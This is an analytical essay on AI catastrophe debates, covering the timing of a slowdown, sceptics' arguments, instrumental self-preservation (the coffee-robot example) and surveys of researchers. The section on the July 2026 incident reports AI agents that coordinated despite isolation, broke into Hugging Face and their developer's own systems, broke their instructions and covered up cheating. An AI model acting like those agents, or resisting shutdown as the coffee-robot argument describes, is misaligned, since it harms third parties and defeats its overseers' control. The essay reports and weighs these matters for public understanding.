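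Amodei also concludes that developers should make the lead time longer. He now describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how training goes wrong. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. If the most useful research needs models that are nearly dangerous, the most valuable time is just before they become dangerous, and developers can extend it only by slowing down.

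How much a delay of a year or two helps depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 16% chance of arriving each year, so that her median is four years. If the safety work is equally likely to take two or five years, she should put the chance of finishing it too late at 44%, and a two-year delay cuts this to 20%. If the work is equally likely to take 10 or 25 years, the same delay only cuts the chance from 91% to 87%. This difference explains much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate a long international slowdown.

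The steps companies have taken so far delay development by much less than a year. On 30 November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

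Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by just 37 days, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of about six months for every new model, and probably longer, since each added day of waiting seems to add slightly less delay. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent. That modelling also badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research earlier in the year.

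*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when best to start a 12-month pause during rapid progress. If everything that safety researchers learn still applies to later models, the best time to start is immediately. If only half of it still applies by the end, and research becomes three times as productive along the way, the best time is about nine months in. Even then, waiting until that point reduces the risk of catastrophe by only about 7% more than pausing at once. The figures depend on one scenario, but they suggest that the nearsightedness Ord describes is a weak reason for delay when the whole period lasts months instead of decades.

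Many opponents of a slowdown doubt that anyone can delay the technology. Gene Munster, an investor quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), expected competition between companies and with China to keep any slowdown small, like going from 200 miles an hour to 195. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The objection about competition is serious, and Amodei accepts part of it. He rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Lifland thinks America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

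Others question the companies' motives. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told the companies they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want to. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but not limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. These objections are good reasons to be careful about who writes the rules, but they don't affect how long the safety work will take.

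Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its products without asking its rivals to do the same. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, the computer scientist David Krueger instead called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. Zuckerberg's argument is plausible for faults that would hurt Meta's own customers. It is weaker for a danger to everyone, because the company that delays bears the loss while its rivals share the benefit.

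Delay also has a downside, even if everyone cooperates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who will die of old age or disease if nothing changes. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

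The world's death rate gives a crude estimate of the trade-off. About 60 million people die each year, or a little over 0.7% of those alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay is worth it for people now alive only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Amodei's extra year passes this test easily if he is right about what researchers could do with it. A tenth year might not, unless the safety work takes decades. This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and including them would justify a much longer wait.

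## Other reasons given for dismissing the problem

Several well-known researchers and writers have argued that superintelligent machines are impossible or would be harmless. If either is true, it doesn't matter whether the lead time is long enough to make them safe. Others accept that there is some danger but think engineers can deal with it as it comes up, or think that talk of extinction is itself harmful.

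### Dismissal and disagreement

People dismiss the safety problem if they think nobody needs to work on it. Those who think the problem is real, but smaller or further off than the most worried people say, or better tackled in another way, are disagreeing with those people without dismissing the problem. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) makes a similar distinction between denialism and scepticism. The survey is a useful catalogue of arguments, but it sorts them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are all mistaken.

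Strong language is a poor guide to whether someone dismisses the safety problem or disagrees about it. In September 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker declined Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", starting with the paperclip machine. But according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Keeping capable agents under human control is a large part of the safety problem, so Pinker is disagreeing about the problem rather than dismissing it. The subtitle of his longer November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also separates "AI safety" from "AI doom".

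The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the arguments for extinction "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), though he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the problem of control, calling every assumption behind a machine takeover "fatally flawed", but its author is concerned about other dangers and recommends that governments test and approve powerful AI systems.

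### Whether superintelligence is possible

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

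Kelly is right that a list of abilities does not always give a ranking. Suppose a machine scores $a_i$ on task $i$ and the best human scores $b_i$. Their overall scores are $\sum w_i a_i$ and $\sum w_i b_i$, and which is higher may depend on the weights $w_i$ given to the tasks. But if $a_i > b_i$ for every task, the machine has the higher overall score for any positive weights. A superintelligence, by definition, outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, so the choice of weights would hardly matter. The idea of a superintelligence is therefore coherent, whether or not anyone can build one.

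Pinker has a better version of the argument, which Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine works out a new technology by pure thought. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, makes a related point about building a virus. He says the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and one piece out of place makes the virus collapse, so he thinks an attempt would more likely fail than work.

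However, human scientists also have to experiment, and some are far better than others at choosing experiments and learning from them. If Pinker is right, there is a limit to how quickly a machine could gain an advantage over people, but the advantage could still be large.

Alexander's main reply is that each generation of language models has been more capable than the last, and he sees no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just below human level. He points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 and 2023 that the models would improve much, and IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated them. But there could also be an unknown ceiling only slightly above human level, in which case machines would become very clever but not superintelligent.

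Alexander also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He takes this as evidence that AI systems have something like general intelligence. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers train newer systems with more computation and more data on almost every subject, which could raise all the scores together even without a general ability. In METR's recent tests, models did much better at coding than at tasks needing judgement, which suggests that some abilities can lag far behind others.

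A few people have claimed that superhuman machines are physically impossible, and the AI100 panel claimed in 2016 that they probably are. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Such evidence is hard to imagine, because a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts, as a brain does. Engineers may still fail to find the right arrangement, but the claim that they never will is a forecast about research, with the usual difficulties of such forecasts.

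### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence helps an agent to achieve its goals but does not supply them.
2. People want to survive and to dominate others because of how their ancestors evolved.
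3. AI systems did not evolve.
4. AI systems will therefore have no such wishes unless people build them in.

LeCun adds that even among humans, the smartest are not the ones who seek power. Business Insider reports that he told the *Financial Times* that fears of extinction were "preposterous". Pinker had made a similar case years earlier, in a passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He writes that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asks why a brilliant robot would want to depose its masters.

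Most of their opponents agree that intelligence does not give a machine its goals, since this is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But they think a machine could resist being switched off without an urge to survive. Russell's example, which Parlons Futur reprints, is a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to keep itself running because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of fetching the coffee if nobody interferes, but there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is

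$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%.$$

Suppose disabling the switch takes a little time, which lowers the 90% to 89%. The robot still does better by disabling it, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Money, computing power and influence over people also make success more likely for a great many goals, so the same reasoning can lead a machine to acquire them.

The example also shows when the reasoning fails. If the chance of being switched off were only 1%, the robot would have an 89.1% chance of getting the coffee with the switch left alone, and would not disable it. A robot that cared more about obeying its owner than about coffee would also leave the switch alone, as would one that never weighed the consequences. Russell's description of LeCun's position as "mathematically false" is therefore too strong, because the mathematics applies only to machines that choose actions purely by how much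 they help achieve a goal.

In a public exchange in 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Both now agreed that the machine would need safeguards, so their disagreement had moved from drives to how hard the safeguards would be to build. LeCun expects ordinary engineers to build them as part of their normal work. He still dismisses the problem, but less strongly than "preposterous" suggests.

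The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a clever machine would be safe because a program able to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that it could understand this and not care. Brooks's view is somewhat more plausible now than in 2019, because language models learn a great deal about what people want, and developers can train them to act on it. Nobody knows whether this training would still work in a system much more capable than the people who trained it.

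### Fixing faults and switching machines off

In a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended the idea of fixing faults as they appear. He expected AI systems to have smaller failures before any that caused extinction, and he expected people to learn from the smaller ones. As an example, he said that a great deal of research on fairness followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. He thought things had about a 90% chance of going well by default. Since Shah works on safety and left about a 10% chance that things would go badly, his view is a disagreement about the problem rather than a dismissal of it.

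His argument requires the small failures to come first, people to notice them, and the repairs to carry over to more capable systems. It also requires that no catastrophic fault slip through. Suppose that over the years there are 20 faults that could each cause a catastrophe, and engineers have a 99% chance of catching each one in time. The chance that they catch all of them is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%,$$

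which leaves an 18% chance of disaster. Shah could fairly reply that engineers get better at catching faults with practice, so the later ones would be less likely to slip through. Whether they get better quickly enough depends on how fast the systems themselves improve.

The computer scientist Michael Littman went further in 2015, comparing the design of specific safety mechanisms for AGI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars, and calling serious study of AGI safety futile until people understand AGI. Engineers did make cars much safer long after inventing them, but millions of people had died in crashes by then, and no crash could have killed everyone or prevented engineers from trying again.

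Pinker once argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would remove any serious risks from AI. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people who point out how things might fail and look for ways to prevent it. He adds that the existing one did not prevent the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If Pinker's argument persuaded everyone to stop worrying, it would remove the safety culture it relies on.

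According to Russell, the most common response among AI researchers may be that people can always switch the machine off. He compares this to saying that you can beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison assumes that the machine is already working against its owners and has some way to act on the world. A program confined to a single building could not stop someone from cutting the power, however clever it was. But companies want their systems connected to the internet, and someone has to realise there is a reason to cut the power. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that companies can still shut down AI systems that go rogue, but that some experts worry future systems will resist being shut down.

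### What the July 2026 incident shows

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without authorisation. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says there were 700 agents and that they were trying to solve a problem. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to coordinate and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it.

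The agents were taking a test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face to do well on it, which is roughly how Russell expects trouble to arise. Nothing suggests that they wanted to dominate anyone. LeCun may therefore be right that AI has no evolved lust for power, but the agents still attacked Hugging Face. However, the test was of hacking skill, so they were already looking for things to break into. The incident does not show that AI systems seek power in other kinds of work, or that they would fight to stay running.

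In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics of extinction forecasts find little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". They still see reason for concern, because the agents broke their instructions and covered up cheating. Volition may matter less than either side supposes. The coffee robot does not need it, and a hack does the computer's owner the same harm whether or not the hacker has it.

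The incident is mixed evidence for Shah's argument. As he predicted, a limited failure came before any catastrophic one, and people learned from it. Singal notes that OpenAI later withheld its newest model because of safety concerns. But it was the victim that noticed the attack, which is a bad sign for a strategy that relies on developers to spot faults. A more capable system might also fail in ways that are harder to notice. OpenAI contained the agents, which shows that people can still stop the systems of 2026, but almost nobody had disputed that.

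### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

After the open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, published a reply. They said the letter drew attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as part of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's existing effects and those worried about its future ones.

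Some critics argue that a speculative danger can take attention from people whom AI is already harming, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. LeCun and Zador, who are much more optimistic about AI than these critics, also complained that takeover scenarios distract from "more mundane but far more likely risks". Some critics add that the distraction suits AI companies. The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate. In his view, people who warn that AI could kill everyone are also advertising how powerful it is.

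Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that researchers with no company ties are just as concerned. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But it does not answer the complaint about attention, because sincere warnings take up just as much news coverage.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, that tested directly whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about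 immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry, at least in the short run. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of lobbying, and the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money. Extinction could most easily crowd out other concerns in those decisions, because time and money are limited in a way that worry may not be.

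The two sets of concerns also overlap. The July incident was both a present harm, since a company suffered a break-in, and a failure of control. A law requiring outside audits or reports of such incidents would be useful to both camps.

Gebru and her co-authors dismiss the safety problem because they think the machines it concerns are imaginary. They take other dangers of AI seriously, and several of them have done more than most people to document these. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, that is a reason to discuss it less or to fund other work more, not evidence about whether superintelligent machines would stay under control.

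### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative to the worried view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually, as tools that people controlled. They distinguish between AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications, which all move at different speeds. A new method may take months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around the products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects on society to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

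They also expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand failures and attacks of any kind, instead of restrictions designed for superintelligence. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* gives examples from their earlier book, such as regulating laboratories that synthesise viruses and keeping power plants off the internet. These measures would help whether the attacker were a person or a machine.

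The main weakness is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer having bought them. AI companies can also adopt their own systems for research almost at once, as Anthropic has done with Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the sort of resilience they recommend, in this case better security, would have stopped the agents. That seems fair for the systems of 2026, but it is less convincing for systems that find weaknesses better than the people defending against them.

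Narayanan and Kapoor present their picture as the median outcome and say that they can't be certain of it. A policy that suits the median outcome may still be a poor one if a less likely outcome would be disastrous. They reply that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Let $p$ be the probability that AI is not normal, $L$ the loss that a drastic measure would prevent in that case, and $C$ the harm it would do otherwise. The measure is worth taking if

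$$pL > (1-p)C.$$

If $p$ is 5%, the loss prevented has to be more than 19 times as large as the harm done. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake will say the loss is easily that large, but someone who doubts the measure would prevent anything will put $L$ close to zero, whatever is at stake. Much of the argument about a ban or a long pause is therefore about whether it would work.

Some of the essay's predictions can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay has significant flaws and that some of its predictions have failed or soon will. Such failures would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had underestimated what AI can do, but would be weaker evidence about how quickly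 its effects spread, on which most of the essay depends.

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they disagree with others about how to tackle the safety problem rather than dismissing it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that "we're not AI skeptics", calls existential threats a valid worry, and is glad that people research them. In a September 2026 essay, summarised in The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), the two argued that alignment cannot make AI safe by itself, so developers should also confine and monitor their systems in case it fails. They wanted defenders to use AI against AI attacks, and critical services to plan how to recover from attacks that succeed. They rejected both the fatalism of the AI safety community and the dismissiveness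 of the cybersecurity community.

### Probabilities of extinction

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in July 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of past superintelligences or accepted theory of how they behave, so the figures rest on personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton more or less concedes this in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, where he calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

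Expertise in AI may not help much with the estimate. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* discusses Marcus's point that most of the worried people inside AI companies know very little about the fields where they expect a catastrophe to start. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of epidemics or power grids. Marcus does not dismiss the problem, though. He thinks Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

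Pinker objected in 2023 that the case for an AI catastrophe adds "one dubious assumption after another", in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Long chains of assumptions do deserve suspicion, because the chances multiply. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the overall chance is below 2%. But at 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%. Few people could say confidently whether a step's chance is 50% or 80%, so the calculation is better support for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable numbers than for the view that the risk is small. It also omits other routes to the same catastrophe, which would raise the total.

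Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, unlike religious ones. Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction, and ten uneventful years would be only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. But people can test many of the steps in the argument for such a forecast, such as whether AI systems exceed their instructions, hide what they have done or resist shutdown. The claim that the risk is negligible is just as hard to test directly, and it depends on the same steps.

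An unreliable estimate of the risk also does not show that the risk is low. Someone who cannot tell whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20% has no grounds for treating it as zero, and would have good reason at either figure to fund safety research and the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The uncertainty would matter much more in deciding whether to support a long international pause, which might be justified at 20% but not at 1%.

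## How many AI researchers are unconcerned, and who they are

Estimating how many AI researchers are unconcerned requires surveys, since quotations from LeCun, Pinker or Hubinger show only individual views. Several teams have polled researchers about the risks of AI, and the share who seem unconcerned ranges from about 1% to almost two thirds, depending mainly on the question.

### The chance of extinction

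In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in more than one way. All respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three direct questions. The basic version asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant covered only catastrophes due to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and another covered only the next 100 years. The table gives Grace and colleagues' results.

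| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI catastrophe in general, but slightly more people gave it at least a 10% chance. Different people answered each version of the question, so chance could explain part of the four-point gap, but mentioning loss of control may also have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

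In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the basic question was 10%, according to Portfolio, twice the 2023 figure. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, 26% gave at least 25%, and the average answer was 18.2%. Answers shifted less than the doubled median suggests, since about 46.5% of respondents across the three versions had already given at least 10% in 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more of them choose 10%.

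The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to the "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, despite ChatGPT and the open letters.

The published percentages only set limits on how many people answered zero. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst of the five outcomes, so at most 36% gave the worst one no chance. A larger group, 42%, gave it less than 5%. Not all of them were dismissing the problem, since even a 3% chance is a good reason to want safety research.

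Researchers' answers also vary much more than a single median suggests. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the basic question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. The models' median of 10% doesn't independently support the researchers' figure, because the models probably learned it from reports of surveys like this one.

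### Support for safety research

In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defines safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, such as making algorithms easier to interpret or studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI. Respondents could therefore want more safety research without wanting more work on superintelligence.

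In another question from 2023, AI Impacts summarised Russell's argument that a very advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers seem to hold a milder form of Ng's view, in which the problem is real but not urgent.

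Researchers were also divided over the pace of development. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress, and 29% chose the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted during 2026, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the pace that makes someone most optimistic isn't necessarily the policy they favour.

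### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who complained about hype.

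Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. That seems right, but asking researchers what worries them most can't show that they think the risk is negligible. A researcher might be almost sure that fake videos will distort an election within three years, and also see a 10% chance of human extinction this century. She may well name the fake videos as her greatest worry, because they are likely, close and already affecting people she knows. A colleague might put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it as his greatest worry, because it would be so much worse than anything else.

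AI Impacts' own respondents answered much as she did. In 2024, 83% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 43% to 46% said the same about scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals.

The 3.4% also leaves out the closely related answers of alignment and control (4.0%) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%). Because one answer could count under several headings, the three together make up at most 8.4%. If the two surveys reached similar people, no more than about one in six of those who give extinction at least a 10% chance would name any of these as their main worry. Very few respondents had no worries, though, as only 1.4% answered "nothing".

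In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much more alarming answers from 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. If organisations and governments took no extra measures, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

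Their "catastrophe" can be far less severe than extinction, however. It could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a level of damage that Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded. The panelists were willing to rate AI risks over three rounds, so probably few of them think the subject is a waste of time. The study is better evidence of which risks such experts rank highest than of how many AI researchers are unconcerned.

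### Who is less worried

Researchers in universities and industry seem to be about equally worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both groups, and Karanam found that about the same share of each named existential risk. Among the 25 interviewees, company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did, but these larger surveys show no matching difference in worry.

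People who have been in the field longest are slightly less worried. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their area, 48% gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Highly cited researchers differed even less from the whole group, as 56% of those cited at least 10,000 times gave it at least a 5% chance.

The median answer on extinction was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. Another table in the paper shows a much wider gap between these groups, but the medians are safer to rely on because that table is hard to reconcile with the overall results.

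There is little evidence about subfields. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 64% disagreed, the most sceptical result in any of these polls. Language researchers may have been unusually sceptical, but the question also covered only catastrophes caused by an AI's decisions, which would exclude a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The poll also predated ChatGPT, which many respondents might not have expected.

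Outside the field, superforecasters are much less worried than AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

### Field's survey of 111 people

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. The list also included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and people from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. The fellowship also funded the survey.

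The survey's statements came from interviews that Vael Gates held with AI researchers in 2022. Field used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts, then rewrote the nine most common as statements. The table gives seven of them. The last three columns show average scores, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety | Academic | Industry |
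|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
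| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field's abstract rounds the 77% up to 78%. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7 and those for industry are all multiples of 1/14, so they seem to come from just seven and 14 people, respectively. The differences between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the opposite, "uncontrollable agent" view, people expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and think researchers should be concerned. These are only tendencies. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have said both, which is consistent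 because a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth worrying about.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It means that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them by the same means, as when Russell's coffee robot keeps itself running. But people can grasp the idea without knowing the term, and at least 14% of respondents expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives despite having at most heard of the term.

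People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to dismiss the risk. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

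The data can't show that reading about AI safety makes researchers worried. Worry may lead them to read about it, or a third factor could cause both. For example, suppose 10 people in a sample of 100 are safety researchers, who all know the term and all reject the claim that risks are overstated. Of the other 90, ten know the term, and half think risks are overstated whether they know it or not. Then 5 of the 20 people who know the term think risks are overstated (25%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). Scepticism is half as common among people who know the term, even though knowing it has no effect on anyone's view in this example.

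People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. If sceptics who had read the arguments and rejected them were especially likely to ignore the email, the survey would make sceptics look less informed than they are.

Field also ran an experiment that more directly tests the theory that ignorance causes dismissal. Respondents read one of four passages, including an essay by Russell and a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction, then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and the changes were too small to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the theory, because one short passage teaches little about AI safety and only 87 people reached this stage.

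The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, but the survey could not show whether that is true either.

### Criticism of the survey questions

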